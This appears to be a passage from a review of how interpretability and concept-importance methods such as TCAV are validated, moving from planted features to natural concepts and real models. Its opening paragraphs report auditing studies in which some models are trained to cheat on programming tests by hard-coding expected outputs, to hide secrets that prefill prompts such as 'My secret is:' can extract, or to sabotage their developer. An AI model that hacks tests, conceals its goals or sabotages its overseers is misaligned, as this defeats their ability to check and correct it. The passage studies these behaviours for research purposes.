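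A ready-made vocabulary doesn't always lead to the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produces the answers the tests expect. The sparse autoencoder surfaced a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and failed to identify the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking whether evidence fits a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the hypothesis. A more capable agent might have made the connection, and they expect that the gap between having evidence and using it may narrow as agents improve.

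Auditors who know what kind of secret to look for have an easier task. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) trained models to keep one of three secrets: a particular word, an encoded instruction in the prompt, or the user's gender. The auditor, a smaller language model, was told the type of secret, and for gender it only had to choose between male and female. In ordinary conversations, information from sparse autoencoders and from the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, improved its guesses in most settings. The same information from the models before this training generally did not help, so the improvement came from what the models had learned.

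The most effective methods again did not use the model's internals. Starting the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and letting it continue succeeded over 90 percent of the time for gender and the encoded instruction. But the internal tools helped much more consistently here than in AuditBench. The two studies used different models, auditors and tasks, so we can't attribute this difference to the auditor's prior knowledge alone. The difference is still consistent with the user study, in which participants rejected the reliant model only when they had both TCAV and a warning.

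The way Cywiński and colleagues planted the secrets also affected the results. For an earlier draft, they trained two of the three kinds of model without adding unrelated conversations. This narrow fine-tuning left traces that made the internal tools unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They corrected the problem by adding ten unrelated conversations for every one that taught the secret.

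Sheshadri and colleagues found similar differences between training methods. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3 percent for the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents and had been trained less strongly against confessing it. The rate was 22.2 percent for the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly against confessing. On the hardest type, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Testing only the easiest models would have greatly overestimated how well the tools work on the others, although the hidden behaviours were the same.

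Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and the agent always makes ten guesses, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would flag a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. With so few models, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 29 to 100 percent, and the false alarm rate could be as high as 84 percent. The saboteurs were also not trained to conceal what they were doing, which makes them more like a stark anomaly than a subtle one.

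Adebayo and colleagues note that someone who controls a model's training can deliberately make post hoc explanations misleading, and this applies to concept scores too. A regulator who suspects such concealment needs a method that works even when the model's developer has tried to defeat it. Testing a method on a planted tag that nobody tried to hide can't show whether it meets that requirement.

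## Whether a pass carries over to natural concepts and real models

Hospitals and regulators want to use concept importance scores on models that nobody built for a test. To get from a passed check to trust in those scores, they need an argument of this form:

1. The method gave correct scores on the checked models.
2. The target model is like the checked models in everything that the method's success depended on.
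3. Therefore the method will give correct scores on the target model.

People who cite a passed check usually mention only the first step and the conclusion. The second step is the weak one, and the check can't support that step because the check contains no information about the target model.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) is unusually explicit about this premise. It introduces artificial datasets for concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts and then use them to predict the label. According to the paper, a finding should transfer to a real task that shares the mechanism behind the finding. For example, some of its results depend on labels that require several conditions to hold at once, so those results should also apply to document checks in which every condition must hold. The paper warns that its accuracies may be higher than real data would give, and that someone may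 read a good result as evidence that a model is safe to deploy.

We know part of the mechanism for concept importance methods. The CAV must point mainly along the concept, and the slope of the output along the CAV must have the same sign as the effect of changing the concept in the input. If either condition fails, the second step is false. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* that people should interpret a single explanation only in the context that produced it.

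In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) test their method on planted features before applying it to a medical task. The method needs no example pictures, because a second model rates how well each image matches each word in a long list, such as the 20,000 most common English words. The method then finds a direction for each word and averages the sensitivities instead of counting their signs. For the planted test, they fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B on drawn shapes with eight pairs of features, such as red and green, and varied how well each feature predicted the label. The method's scores correlated at 0.53 with the measured effects of changing the features.

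That correlation leaves about 72 percent of the variation in the effects unexplained. The correlation within individual pairs was above 0.6 for six pairs, but it was not significantly positive for the two pairs that concerned position in the image. Janizek and colleagues then applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. They treated high scores on the photographs as hypotheses and tested them by altering the images, rather than relying on the drawn shapes alone.

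### From a hospital tag to image quality

Suppose TCAV has passed a check with a planted hospital tag, and a hospital wants to know whether its own bone-age model relies on image quality. It might, because the clinic that sees most of the youngest children has an old machine that produces grainy X-rays. This case differs from the check in at least five ways.

The networks in the X-ray study by Adebayo and colleagues relied heavily on the planted signals, but grain might change the hospital model's probabilities by only a few percentage points. If the model relies strongly on grain, the pass still gives some reason to expect TCAV to detect it. A neutral score is little evidence against weak reliance, though, because the signs of small sensitivities are unreliable.

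A tag is also one small pattern in one place, while image quality is a mixture of grain, sharpness and contrast across the whole picture, so passing the tag test gives little support for trusting TCAV on image quality. The same X-ray study also provides direct evidence against trusting it, because TCAV missed a blurred background in networks that relied on the blur. Blur is much closer to image quality than a tag is, so the hospital should give that failure more weight than the pass.

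Correlation with other concepts is a bigger problem. An experimenter can paste a tag onto any X-ray, but the grainy X-rays mostly show small hands. A CAV trained on them will partly represent small hands, which a bone-age model can be expected to use. TCAV could therefore give grain a high score even if the model doesn't use grain. Passing the tag test doesn't support the claim that the model uses grain unless the analyst removes this correlation, for instance by comparing grainy and clear X-rays of children of the same age.

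Janizek and colleagues describe a similar problem with chest X-rays. In one hospital's images, a marker in the corner may be correlated with pneumonia. A model that uses only the lungs will then predict pneumonia more often when the marker is present, and a method that merely correlates concepts with predictions will rate the marker as important. They reproduced the problem with drawn shapes by reversing a feature's correlation with the label between the training images and the images used for the explanation. Their method identified the correct direction of the feature's effect in 92 percent of 60 cases, compared with 18 percent for a correlational method. Both methods had worked well when the two sets of images were alike, so both would have passed a check without the reversal.

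The analyst can improve her concept examples by adding artificial grain to clear X-rays. This gives her pairs that differ only in grain, as she would have with a tag, and restores some of the support that the pass provides. But she then has to assume that the network responds to artificial grain as it does to grain from the old machine. Using the clinic's own X-rays avoids that assumption but brings back the correlation between grain and small hands.

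Finally, the hospital's model may be much larger than the networks in the check. Passing the check doesn't show whether the method works on a larger model, and size can also change how much a network relies on the planted signal. When Goyal and colleagues trained networks to recognise coloured handwritten digits, a ResNet-100 depended more on the colours than a small network with two convolutional layers. A planted signal that a small network ignores may therefore matter to a large one, so the experimenter has to measure reliance again for each size.

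Small doubts about each difference add up. If each of the five differences has an 80 percent chance of leaving the method's reliability intact, and the chances are independent, the chance that all five do is only 33 percent. A pass justifies much more trust when the target resembles the planted feature, such as a sticker from another hospital.

Failures often carry over more easily than passes do. A method that can't distinguish left from right in simple drawings is unlikely to do better with the position of a lesion in a photograph, where more things vary at once.

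### TCAV against measured effects, from drawn bars to faces

Goyal and colleagues compared TCAV with causal concept effects on four datasets, some much more natural than others: the red and green bars, coloured digits, photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in, and photographs of celebrities' faces, where the concept was blonde hair and the task was to tell women from men. They varied how often the concept appeared in each class and trained a network on each version. For the first three datasets, they could measure the effect exactly by remaking each picture with the concept changed. For the faces, they changed the hair colour with StarGAN, a generative network.

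The table shows some of the results. The second column gives the share of images with the concept in each of the two classes.

| Concept | Share in each class | Measured effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
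| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Blonde hair | 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Blonde hair | 99% and 50% | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Blonde hair | 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overstates the importance of correlated concepts. The last two columns aren't directly comparable, since a neutral TCAV score is normally 0.5 and a neutral effect is 0. But a score of 0.76 for a colour that has no effect is still a serious error, and TCAV gave blonde hair almost the same score when its effect was only 0.05. In this study, the error TCAV made on drawn bars also appeared on photographs of faces, so someone who had seen only the results for the bars could have predicted it.

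TCAV mostly ordered the networks correctly, but this doesn't show that it measures reliance, because reliance and correlation rose together in these networks. Across the four datasets, the published figures allow 43 comparisons between two networks trained on different versions of the same dataset. TCAV gave the higher score to the network with the larger effect in 38 of them, tied in three and got two wrong. Goyal and colleagues also tested a crude alternative that measures only correlation, by subtracting the average prediction for images without the concept from the average for images with it. It ordered 42 of the 43 pairs correctly. Ordering networks is also a different task from the one a user normally has, which is to compare several concepts in one network.

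Even the most natural of these datasets is partly artificial. Blonde hair occurs naturally in the photographs, but Goyal and colleagues selected the training images to create the correlation with gender. They also chose bathrooms and showers because these are hard to tell apart. When the classes were easier to tell apart, the networks ignored the pasted object.

### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

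*CEBaB* tests explanations of language models on natural text. It starts with 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote the comments about food, service, ambiance or noise, while keeping everything else the same. A worker might turn praise for the lobster into a complaint, or remove any mention of it. The result is 15,089 texts. The reference effect is the difference between a model's predicted ratings for two versions of the same review.

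The researchers compared the explanation methods with a simple matching baseline. To estimate how the model's output would change if a review's praise for the food became a complaint, the baseline finds another real review with bad food but the same service, ambiance and noise, according to a classifier. It then subtracts the model's output for the first review from its output for the second. The baseline needs no access to the model's internals, yet most methods did worse. On a BERT model that predicted ratings from one to five stars, no method beat the baseline at estimating either the direction or the size of the effects.

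For each review, the version of TCAV in this study returns a list of sensitivities, one for each possible rating, instead of counting signs. The researchers compared this list with the measured change using cosine distance, which is 0 for the same direction, 1 for unrelated directions and 2 for opposite ones. On the BERT model, TCAV scored 1.00, the same as random explanations, while the baseline scored 0.61.

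Unlike the baseline, however, TCAV had no information about whether the food was supposed to get better or worse, so it returned the same list in both cases. Suppose that list has a cosine distance of 0.4 from the effect of better food. If worse food has the opposite effect, the distance from that effect is 1.6, and the average is 1.0. If the test contains both directions about equally often, TCAV could look random on this measure even with a good CAV. The researchers say the reason for TCAV's result needs further analysis.

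This can't explain the whole result, because INLP, a method that deletes a concept from the model's representation, wasn't given the direction either, yet it tied with the baseline on cosine distance. On a measure that compares only the sizes of the effects, TCAV did well when the model chose between positive and negative, but worse than random explanations when there were three or five ratings. Part of the reason may be that TCAV's sensitivities are only local slopes.

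### Counterfactual texts from a causal graph

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human writers with a fully controlled artificial process. Each dataset has a causal graph of which concepts influence which others, and an equation for each concept. The language model GPT-4o then turns the concept values into a text.

One example is an interview with a 43-year-old African American man who works as a psychiatric nurse. In the causal graph, a nurse's department depends on gender, race and chance. Each department has a number, such as 1 for intensive care and 2 for psychiatry. The equation starts with 0.4, adds 0.5 for a man, nothing for this nurse's race, and a random number, then rounds the sum. If the random number was 0.8, the sum is 1.7, which rounds to 2, so the nurse works in psychiatry. Changing the gender to female while keeping the same random number lowers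 the sum to 1.2, which rounds to 1, so the nurse works in intensive care.

GPT-4o then writes the interview again with the new gender and department. It receives the same conversation outline and invented facts about the nurse as before, and a setting that makes its output repeatable. The reference effect of gender is the difference between the explained model's predictions for the two interviews.

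This effect differs slightly from the one Goyal and colleagues defined, because the department changes along with the gender. If a model uses only the department, gender has an effect here, but it would have none if everything else stayed the same. Both results are correct, but someone who uses TCAV to find out whether a model uses gender wants the effect with everything else held fixed.

Toker and colleagues call their rewritten texts "silver" counterfactuals. The texts are gold with respect to the artificial process, because they follow exactly from its equations and settings, but the process simplifies the real world and a language model wrote the texts. When 13 annotators compared the texts with the intended concept values, they found 94 percent of the values there, but only 85 percent for job applications.

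The three datasets are for predicting workplace violence from interviews with nurses, a disease from forum posts about symptoms, and quality from job applicants' personal statements. Toker and colleagues explained five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen on these tasks, and used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without further training.

Their new measure, order-faithfulness, tests whether an explanation ranks effects in the right order, so its scores need not be in the same units as the effects. The table gives an invented case with three classes and two concept changes.

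| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect of more experience | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Measured effect of more education | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Explanation's score for experience | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Explanation's score for education | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

For class A, experience has both the higher effect and the higher score. For class B, education has the higher effect but the lower score. For class C, experience is lower in both. The explanation has the right order in two of three classes, so its order-faithfulness is 0.67. Guessing gives about 0.5 if there are no ties. For a whole dataset, a simpler version counts the pairs of concepts that the method ranks in the right order of overall importance.

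The next table shows both versions. The first column of figures gives each method's average over the datasets and models Toker and colleagues ran it on. The second gives the number of correctly ordered pairs, calculated from their published scores for the three fine-tuned models.

| Type of method | Order-faithfulness, single texts | Concept pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.74 | 183 of 210 |
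| Matching on predicted concepts (two versions) | 0.69 | 165 and 178 of 210 |
| Matching with a general encoder (two versions) | 0.64 and 0.65 | 136 and 140 of 210 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.49 | 121 of 210 |
| Concept erasure (disease data only) | 0.46 | 39 of 63 |
| ConceptSHAP with TCAV's vectors | not tested | 88 of 210 |

Matching methods look for existing texts that resemble the original but have the new concept value. They differ in how they measure resemblance. The encoders in the table are models that turn texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. Matching methods did best overall, but even the best had considerable room for improvement.

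ConceptSHAP got 88 pairs right, while random rankings would average 105. If its nine rankings were independent, random ones would land at least this far from the average about one time in nine, so ConceptSHAP did no better than guessing but not clearly worse. This tests TCAV's score only indirectly. ConceptSHAP builds its concept vectors the way TCAV does, but it divides credit for the model's predictive performance among the concepts, so a concept that changes the output without making it more accurate could get little credit.

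Some of the best method's advantage probably came from its similarity to the model it was explaining, so that advantage may not carry over to other models. The method used a DeBERTa model fine-tuned to predict the same labels as the explained models, one of which was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa. On that model, its order-faithfulness for single texts was 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the next best method. On GPT-4o, its lead shrank to 0.70 against 0.68, and it came last of the six methods tested at ranking concepts for GPT-4o's judgements of job applicants.

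GPT-4o was also less sensitive to some demographic concepts than the small models. Changing an applicant's race moved its predictions by an average of 0.42, summed over all classes, compared with 0.72 for DeBERTa. Toker and colleagues suspect that later stages of GPT-4o's training reduced its reliance on such concepts. However, they had trained DeBERTa, but not GPT-4o, on data in which race mattered, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. If deployed models rely only weakly on the concepts that regulators care about most, a check on small models that rely on them strongly will be a poor guide.

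### Whether methods keep their ranking

Evidence is mixed on whether the best method on one benchmark is also the best on others. If it were, users could choose a method by its ranking without knowing how accurate it would be on their own model.

Within *LIBERTy*, the ranking was fairly stable. Of the six methods that Toker and colleagues ran on single texts from all three datasets, the fine-tuned matcher always ranked first and counterfactuals written by a language model always ranked last. But the three datasets have the same design and the same language model wrote all the texts, so this is a mild test of the ranking's stability.

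The ranking of methods changed between benchmarks with different designs. According to Toker and colleagues, Gat and colleagues found in 2023 that counterfactuals written by a language model beat matching on *CEBaB*. In Toker and colleagues' own study, matching did better. They suggest that people and language models both make small edits to an existing text, so a language model can imitate the human references well without getting the effects right.

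Their choice of prompt may have contributed a little. In their comparison on job applications, a prompt that told the language model to keep all other concepts fixed scored 0.58 on order-faithfulness, against 0.54 for the prompt used in the main study. Every matching method scored above 0.58 on the same models, so using that prompt would not have restored the earlier ranking.

Goyal and colleagues' published results show a similar reversal between two versions of their method, which uses a generative model to estimate causal concept effects. One version generates both pictures of a pair, and the other edits an existing picture. On the bars and the scenes, where the exact effects were known, the version that generates both pictures came closer to them in seven of eight conditions. In one of them, the exact effect was 0.69 and the two estimates were 0.65 and 0.35. On the faces, the editing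 version was closer to the reference in all five conditions, but that reference also came from editing existing photographs with a generative network. The editing version may be more accurate on faces, or it may only appear so because it shares some of the reference's errors.

The methods that use TCAV's vectors did poorly on both text benchmarks. But the researchers used different adaptations of TCAV, so this agreement is weaker evidence than two tests of the same method would be.

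A limited search found no study that scores the same methods on both planted features and natural concepts and reports how well the two sets of results agree. Such a study would need a fair number of methods, because with only eight, the rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 0.05 level. It would also need to include methods that fail the planted check, to show whether those that pass do better on natural concepts than those that fail.

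### Realism and certainty about the answer

Testing methods only on natural concepts, rather than planted features, is difficult because the correct answer isn't known for certain. Estimating it requires producing the picture or text that would have existed if one concept had been different, and every way of doing this has a weakness.

| Check | What is natural | How researchers change the concept | Main doubt |
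|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | Nothing | Draw the bar again in the other colour | Whether the result applies to anything else |
| Scenes with a pasted object | The photographs | Leave the object out | The object doesn't belong to the scene |
| Faces | The photographs and the hair colour | Edit the hair with a generative network | The network may change other things too |
| *CEBaB* | The original reviews | Ask people to rewrite the review | Different people rewrite it differently |
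| *LIBERTy* | Parts of the outlines | Run the artificial process again | A language model wrote all the texts |

The doubt about human rewriting can be measured with 176 pairs of texts in *CEBaB*, each consisting of two crowdworker rewrites of the same review with the same goal. In most pairs, readers' overall ratings of the two rewrites differed by at most one star. That is reasonable agreement, but changing the noise level from bad to good raises the rating by only 0.72 stars on average, so for a single review the choice of writer can affect the rating as much as the concept does.

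Errors of this kind can make a perfect method look mediocre. Suppose two concepts have true effects of 0.10 and 0.05, and each reference value has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The reference then puts the two in the right order only 76 percent of the time, so a method that is always right agrees with it only that often. Averaging over 100 reviews cuts the random error to a tenth and practically solves the problem. Averaging doesn't remove errors that go the same way every time, such as those that arise if people who make the food sound worse usually make the whole review sound angrier.

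Toker and colleagues defend artificial data on the principle that an explanation is faithful if it describes the model correctly, whether the model learned from the real world or an invented one. The causal graph therefore doesn't have to be true, and the researchers only need to know how the model responds when a concept changes. This is a good answer to the complaint that their graphs are unrealistic, but it establishes only that the reference is right for these models and texts. A method that does well on them may not do well on a real applicant's letter, so the second step of the transfer argument still needs support.

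The certainty also depends partly on how they define the effect. In the nurse example, the man in the first interview has a name but the woman in the second does not, and the opening small talk also changes. If any of this changes the explained model's output, that change counts as part of the effect of gender. The reference is exact even though GPT-4o changes more than the concept, because the definition includes whatever GPT-4o changes.

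Researchers can also test the tools that make the references. Goyal and colleagues propose two such tests for their generative model. The model should find a large effect when the concept is the class label, and none when it is a dummy concept assigned at random. They found an average effect of 0.152 in the first test, where they expected at most about 0.2, and 0.003 in the second. They say that failing these tests suggests that an estimate is badly wrong, but passing them doesn't show that it is correct. They reported these results for coloured digits, so using them to support the estimates on faces means assuming that a pass on the digits carries over to photographs.
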